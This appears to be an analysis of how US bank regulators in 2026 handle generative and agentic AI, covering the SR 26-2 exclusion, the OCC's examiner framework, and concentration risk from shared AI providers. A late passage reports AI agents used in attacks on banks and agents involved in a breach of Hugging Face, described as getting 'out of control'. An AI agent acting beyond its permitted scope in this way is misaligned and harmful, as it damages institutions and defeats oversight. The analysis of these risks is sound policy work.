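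Suppose the bank uses a chatbot to draft letters about those loans. Under SR 11-7, it was debatable whether the chatbot was a model, because it calculates probabilities to write a letter but the letter is not a quantitative estimate. The footnote settles the question by excluding generative AI. This hardly matters for a letter confirming an appointment. But a lender that turns someone down has to give the real reasons, and a chatbot might invent a plausible one. The risk depends on what the letter is for and whether an employee checks it, but neither affects whether the guidance applies.

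Of the three systems, an agent that approves payments could lose the most money in a short time, but it is also outside the guidance if it runs on generative AI. Replacing it with software that follows simple fixed rules would not bring it into scope, because SR 26-2 excludes such software too. If the agent uses a machine-learning model to estimate the chance of fraud, the guidance covers that model but not the agent's decision to send the money.

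### Whether the exclusion leaves a gap

The argument that it does has four steps:

1. Generative and agentic systems can harm a bank in much the same way as a faulty model, when people rely on output that is wrong or use a system for something it cannot do well.
2. Model risk guidance is where the agencies explain how to prevent such harm, through validation, effective challenge and an inventory of the models in use.
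3. SR 26-2 does not apply to these systems, and the agencies did not publish a substitute alongside it.
4. Without one, some banks will check the systems less carefully, and examiners will have more trouble getting them to improve.

The agencies say in the footnote that a bank's existing risk management and governance should guide its choice of controls for any tool that SR 26-2 does not cover. American Banker's opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* takes a similar view. It acknowledges a "governance gap" but attributes the exclusion to the speed of the technology, not necessarily to a belief that these tools need no governance. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, also argued that examiners have tools they can use now.

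The instruction to use appropriate controls shows that banks are still responsible for their chatbots and agents, but it does not specify what good controls look like. Banks with experienced model risk teams can adapt the methods of SR 26-2, and many probably will. The instruction offers little to banks without such teams, which are the most likely to need help.

Regulators can also act against unsafe or unsound practices, whatever the technology, which is an important backstop if an AI agent starts losing large sums. This power is much less useful for getting a bank to test the agent beforehand, given the OCC and FDIC's new limits on supervisory criticism. Those limits refer to generally accepted standards, and the agencies declined to write guidance for generative and agentic AI that could have helped such standards form.

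In July 2026, Bowman argued for lighter treatment of low-risk uses. The argument is persuasive for those uses. If a bank had to run a full validation before employees could use a chatbot to summarize meetings, it would spend a lot of money to prevent very little harm, and might give up on a useful tool. But this is a reason to sort AI by risk, and the footnote sorts it by technology, so it excludes both the meeting summarizer and the payment agent. SR 26-2 takes a better approach to the models it does cover, matching the rigor of the checking to how much the bank relies on a model and for what purpose.

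There is a reasonable case for waiting. SR 11-7 lasted 15 years, and detailed instructions written for the chatbots of 2024 would already have been a poor fit for the agents of 2026. These facts favor short, frequently revised guidance over no guidance. The gap in April was therefore real, though narrower than the exclusion suggests. It mattered most for agents that can act on their own and for banks with little expertise.

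### The promised request and the OCC's framework

In the April bulletin, the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and on banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December. Such a request would only start the process, and the agencies collected a full set of answers to one in 2021 without producing joint guidance on AI.

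The OCC has since acted on its own, issuing a framework for its examiners on November 4, 2026. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), signed by James Gallagher, the chief national bank examiner, announced the framework. Following an executive order published in October, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for the technologies that the government previously called artificial intelligence, as well as their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term does not refer specifically to machines that far surpass human beings. A footnote says that SI helped to prepare the document and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

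Because SR 26-2 still covers other AI, the OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic AI. The framework's 16 components include testing, cybersecurity, vendors and human oversight. They address some of the difficulties of applying the 2011 guidance to AI. For example, examiners can consider whether the amount of validation suits a system that changes often, gives different answers to the same question or depends on a vendor's continuously updated model. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, also mentions records of what an agent may do and which data it may access, and tests of whether the bank can suspend it and recover.

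The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. The tier may depend on the consequences of a failure, how much agency the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it, but not on how sophisticated the technology is. The OCC says, for example, that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. The footnote in SR 26-2 does not make this distinction. Under this method, the payment agent would warrant tighter limits and more independent checking than the chatbot, at least if somebody reads the chatbot's letters before they leave the bank.

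Legally, however, the framework is weaker than ordinary guidance. It sets no supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess their own systems, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Most of its suggestions describe what a bank "may" or "could" do, so an examiner would struggle to present them as the generally accepted standards now required to support a supervisory criticism.

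Banks are still unlikely to ignore the framework. Two weeks after it came out, PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) reported that Alexander Boyd, a lawyer at Polsinelli, urged banks to review their controls, vendor contracts and incident response plans. Boyd was especially concerned about agents that can change account records or carry out transactions. A bank preparing for an examination could start by documenting what its AI tools may do, what customer data they can reach and who can shut them down. If banks follow such advice, the framework will fill much of the practical gap at OCC-supervised institutions, even though it is not binding.

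The OCC's framework is not addressed to Fed or FDIC examiners, the federal supervisors of state-chartered banks. State regulators have given those banks some help. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the regulators' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers in September 2026 that state examiners may use when they inspect AI. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, so this material could reach far more banks than the OCC's framework, though most of them are much smaller than those the OCC supervises.

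## Dependence on a few AI providers and risks to the financial system

The OCC's framework and the state regulators' playbook both help an examiner look at one bank at a time. An examiner can ask whether a bank chose its AI supplier carefully and how the bank would cope without that supplier. These questions are about third-party risk, which a bank takes on by relying on an outside company. Concentration risk is the danger to the financial system when many banks rely on the same few suppliers. It is hard to see from inside any one bank, because ten banks could each give good answers about the same supplier and still all lose it at once.

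### Ten banks and their providers

Suppose each of ten banks has a 1 percent chance of losing its AI provider in a given year. If every bank has its own provider and the providers fail independently, an average of 10 × 0.01, or 0.1, banks lose their provider each year, and a year with any failures usually affects only one bank. If all ten use the same provider, the average is still 0.1, but there is a 1 percent chance that all ten banks lose it in the same year and a 99 percent chance that none do.

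| | Ten independent providers | Two providers, five banks each | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of banks affected in a year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one bank is affected | 9.6% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are affected | 1 in 100 quintillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

Each bank's own risk is 1 percent in every column. A bank therefore has no selfish reason to avoid the provider that everyone else uses, and an examiner who considers only that bank has no reason to object. The extra harm comes from banks losing the service at the same time. If one bank cannot make payments for a day, its customers are annoyed and other banks carry on, but if ten banks cannot, employers may miss payroll, and depositors who can't tell a technical fault from insolvency may try to withdraw their money.

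The first column probably understates the risk with real providers, because ten AI vendors may rent computers from the same cloud company or resell the same underlying model, and a bank may not know it. A flawed update to a shared credit model could also cause all ten banks to misjudge the same borrowers, and that might take much longer to notice than an outage.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks, showing that one supplier's mistake can disrupt many firms on the same day. It is still a forecast that many banks will lose an AI model in the same way and suffer serious harm. The harm would depend on what the banks use the model for; losing a tool that summarizes meetings, for example, would hardly matter.

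### Which powers reach the provider

The agencies' joint guidance on third-party risk, issued in June 2023, applies to banks and covers their AI vendors like any other supplier. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that banks should keep an inventory of all third-party relationships and watch most closely those that support "critical activities", whose failure could seriously hurt the bank or its customers. The guidance also lists what to consider when negotiating a contract and monitoring the supplier.

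The agencies said in a 2024 guide for community banks that hiring a third party does not diminish a bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law (Reg Report, *Joint guidance offers approach for managing third-party relationship risks at community banks*, 2024). Bowman had objected that the 2023 guidance did too little to lighten the burden on smaller banks (Reg Report, *Guidance for risk management in third-party relationships issued by agencies*, 2023).

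The agencies announced a proposed replacement on September 11, 2026, in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). They later extended the comment period by a month, to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), so the 2023 guidance remains in force. The Fed has also proposed a separate guide for the community banks it supervises, which partly addresses Bowman's earlier complaint.

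The proposal would give banks more freedom. They could skip a detailed inventory of low-risk suppliers, and examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about its own risks. The agencies would drop the category of critical activities and ask banks to concentrate on "higher-risk" relationships. Banks could also share the work of checking suppliers through a consortium or a standard-setting organization. Like the 2023 guidance, the new version would be nonbinding and would apply only to banks.

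None of the changes that Morrison Foerster describes deals specifically with AI or concentration. An AI provider could still count as higher-risk, because the definition covers relationships whose disruption could materially harm the bank's finances. The definition also requires a material likelihood of disruption. That condition makes sense for a single bank with limited time, but it could exclude the case in the table's last column, where each bank correctly reports that disruption at its provider is unlikely and nobody assesses the combined risk across banks.

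Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, the OCC can regulate and examine certain services that a company performs for a bank as if the bank were performing them on its own premises, as Hudson Cook's *OCC Requests Feedback on Community Banks' Engagement* notes. The Act may not cover every AI service, because Congress wrote it with work such as bookkeeping and check processing in mind. Running a bank's fraud detection is fairly similar to that work. Selling the same chatbot to banks, law firms and students is less similar, and a firm that does this might dispute an examiner's right to inspect it.

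On December 1, 2026, Gould asked Congress to affirm explicitly that the agencies may supervise "core processors and other third-party service providers" under the Act and, where appropriate, take enforcement action against them, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Touts $64 Billion in Freed Capital, GENIUS Act Rule* (2026). Gould described the authority as existing already, but his request suggests he thought a provider might challenge it.

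Regulators have focused mostly on core processors, or core service providers, which run the main software behind a bank's accounts and payments. In November 2025, the OCC asked for comments on small banks' dealings with them. Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) says the request may signal interest in regulating such services more directly. In September 2026, alongside the proposed guidance, the agencies issued a statement on supervising some core provider services (OCC, *2026 Bulletins*, 2026). *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that regulators said these firms sometimes tell banks very little and can disrupt their checks. An AI developer is not normally a core provider, but a core provider may build another company's model into its software.

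Examining a provider can make a failure less likely, and good planning by a bank can limit the damage, but neither changes how many banks share the provider. Ten banks may also all plan to switch to the same backup provider, which may not have the capacity to take them all on the same day.

### Hsu on sharing responsibility

In June 2024, three weeks after devoting only five sentences of his Senate testimony to AI, Hsu spoke at a Financial Stability Oversight Council conference about AI's dangers to the whole financial system. According to the summary published by Mondo Visione, both the use of AI and its "weaponization" could threaten financial stability. These risks need different remedies because a bank can slow down its own use of AI but not a criminal's.

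Hsu suggested that banks adopt AI in stages, using it first as a source of information, then as an assistant, and then as an agent. A bank would move to the next stage only when it had controls in place and knew who was accountable.

Hsu also proposed a "shared responsibility" model, an idea from cloud computing. A cloud company typically secures its buildings and machines, while the customer decides who may log in and what data to store. For a bank's AI, the developer might have to test the system, disclose its known weaknesses and give notice before changing it. The bank would decide what the system may do, limit its access to data and check its output. This division is meant to stop each side from assuming that the other has dealt with a problem.

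This is consistent with the rule that a bank keeps its full responsibility, because the bank can answer to its regulator for everything while its contract makes the developer do part of the work. A very large bank might persuade an AI company to promise notice of every change in its contract, but a bank with three branches will probably be offered standard terms. Hsu's speech could not oblige developers to accept their share, so the idea depends on a bank's bargaining power unless Congress or the agencies give it legal force.

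### Barr's scenarios

Barr discussed AI's risks to the financial system in several speeches in 2025. In February he described one future in which generative AI mostly assists people and another in which it transforms the economy. In April he called these "hypotheticals" and said parts of both would probably come true. His warnings about financial markets should therefore count as forecasts.

One warning was that AI agents might converge on the same trading strategies. If many firms tell their agents to maximize profit and the agents learn from similar data, a piece of bad news could lead them all to sell the same asset. The agents would treat the resulting fall in price as more bad news and sell again. This could happen even if the firms used different AI providers, though sharing one would make similar behavior more likely. Backup computers would not help, because the concentration is in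 decisions rather than suppliers.

Human review works better as a safeguard for some transactions than for others. At the House hearing on December 1, 2026, the OCC said that the need for a person to review an AI-driven transaction depends partly on how hard the transaction is to reverse, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill Bank Regulators Over United Fidelity Failure* (2026). By that standard, sales in a falling market deserve a good deal of review, but they are also the transactions a firm has the least time to review.

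Barr also worried about pressure from less regulated firms. In the April speech, he said that financial technology companies, or fintechs, can adopt generative AI quickly because they have newer systems, fewer products and investors who expect fast results. Banks are slower but have more customers, data and experience managing risk. Competition could push banks to adopt AI sooner, and so could partnerships in which they buy from fintechs or invest in them. Technology developed outside regulated banking would then enter it rapidly, and Barr wanted banks and regulators to monitor that technology before banks adopted it.

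In such partnerships, the fintech may want to protect what Barr called its "secret sauce". The bank and the fintech also have to settle who owns the customer data and whether the fintech may feed it back into its model. Barr advised banks to choose partners that are open about how they develop their tools. This is sensible for one bank, but a bank cannot tell from a fintech's disclosures about its own work how many other fintechs have built on the same model.

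Barr's speech on deepfakes, also in April 2025, had more evidence behind it. Criminals already use these AI-made imitations of a person's face or voice. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call with what appeared to be colleagues. A bank that identifies customers by voice already has reason to worry about such fraud. The idea that deepfakes could destabilize a whole banking system is much more speculative, although a convincing fake of a bank's chief executive admitting to losses might start a run.

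In November 2025, Barr warned against lowering guardrails as the agencies were starting to narrow supervisory criticism. This policy judgment doesn't depend on his most dramatic scenarios, because weaker supervision would matter even if AI only helped ordinary criminals write better emails.

### Cyberattacks and the limits on examiners

By the autumn of 2026, regulators' concern about AI had shifted towards cyberattacks. On September 29, Bowman called for "proactive risk management" and said that banks' boards and managers should be active in preventing cyber incidents, and that supervisors should tailor their oversight to a bank's size and complexity (Campbell 2026, *Bowman*). This gives the main responsibility to banks, which are best placed to repair their own systems.

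Matching oversight to a bank's size works well for third-party risk, since a small bank's failure does limited damage. It works less well when many banks depend on the same provider. If 500 small banks use the same software, an attacker who breaks into it may reach all of them, and together they might matter as much as one large bank. For such risks, supervisors would do better to consider the provider's size.

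Two weeks later, Reuters reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) that three top US regulators, including the Fed, were questioning banks about their use of advanced AI. The regulators asked, for example, whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents for cyber defense, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Sources also expected closer attention to banks' dependence on outside technology providers.

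The report relies on six unnamed people and shows what regulators were asking, not what they had concluded. It suggests that regulators' supervision had become more active in private than their public testimony indicated. Examiners can ask questions without first proving that harm is likely, but that doesn't settle what they can do about an unsatisfactory answer.

Anand and colleagues mixed forecasts with events that had already happened. One forecast came from a senior executive at a large European bank, who feared major damage to banking and markets within six months. CrowdStrike had already said that a person in China probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. Agents developed by OpenAI had also been involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. These incidents are good evidence that AI can help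 people attack banks and that agents can get out of control, but much weaker evidence that either could bring down a financial system.

In October, Warren went further and called on the regulators to scrap their recent limits on supervisory criticism because these could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The OCC and FDIC's August standards also restrict supervisory "lookbacks", Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. A lookback typically means reviewing past activity to find out how far a problem spread, which could be useful if a bank discovered that an AI system had been making the same mistake for a year.

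Her argument is strongest for weaknesses that are unlikely to cause trouble in any given year but could be ruinous if they did, such as an untested plan for restoring customer accounts after an attack, because an examiner may struggle to show that material harm can reasonably be expected. Her argument is weaker when a bank has left a known security hole open, because attackers look for such holes and the examiner can probably meet the new standard. Lifting the limits would also have only a limited effect on concentration, because even under the old standards an examiner could criticize a bank for relying on a popular provider but could not supply a less popular one that was just as good.

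### Whether large providers are safer

The best reply to concerns about concentration is that a large provider may be more secure than a small one, because it can afford specialists, spare data centers and constant monitoring. Ten banks using ten mediocre providers might have more failures in total than ten banks all using the best one. The table leaves out this advantage because it assumes that every provider is equally reliable.

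How much more reliable the shared provider must be depends on how fast the harm grows with the number of banks affected. If losing ten banks' systems is ten times as bad as losing one, any improvement in reliability justifies sharing. But suppose the harm grows with the square of the number of banks, so that losing ten is 100 times as bad. Ten independent providers, each serving one bank and each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, would then cause an average of 0.109 units of harm a year, where one unit is the harm from losing a single bank's systems. One shared provider with the same chance of failure would cause an average of 1 unit a year. To do no more harm than the ten, it would need a failure rate of about 0.11 percent, roughly a ninth of theirs.

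A very good provider might manage that against accidents. Attacks are harder to withstand, because a company that serves many banks is worth far more effort to break into. In 2024 Barr said that banks' reliance on third parties had grown considerably and brought the potential for greater cyber risk, National Mortgage News reported. Size can therefore improve a provider's defenses but also make it a better target, and nobody has published failure rates that would show which effect is larger for AI companies.

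Another reply is that telling small banks to use more suppliers is pointless because they have little choice. PYMNTS's *Community Banks' Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can't Replace* (2026) observes that these banks have few realistic alternatives to their core providers and little bargaining power, and that the fees for leaving can make an exit plan worthless. This is a good argument against blaming the banks, but it makes concentration more of a concern, because customers who cannot leave have no way to force a provider to improve.

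The evidence of lock-in concerns core software. A bank that buys AI directly may be less locked in, because several companies sell capable models and replacing a chatbot is easier than moving every customer's account to a new system. This advantage shrinks if the bank builds its procedures around one model, and it disappears if the AI is part of the core provider's software, because the core provider then chooses the model.

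The FDIC is considering a way to make more technology suppliers available to banks. Lucy (2026), in *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks*, reported that the agency was in early discussions with trade groups about an organization to certify providers that pass voluntary checks. A small bank could then consider a new supplier without investigating it from scratch. But if only the biggest companies applied, certification might lead even more banks to use them.

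In January 2026 the American Bankers Association urged the OCC to modernize how it supervises and examines third-party providers, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers recommendations for improving third-party supervision* (2026). It also recommended steps that providers should take to increase competition, which would help most where small banks now have few alternatives. In May, after a discussion that included banks, generative AI companies and cloud companies, four trade groups proposed reforms to third-party risk management, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Financial Services Industry Outlines Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms*.
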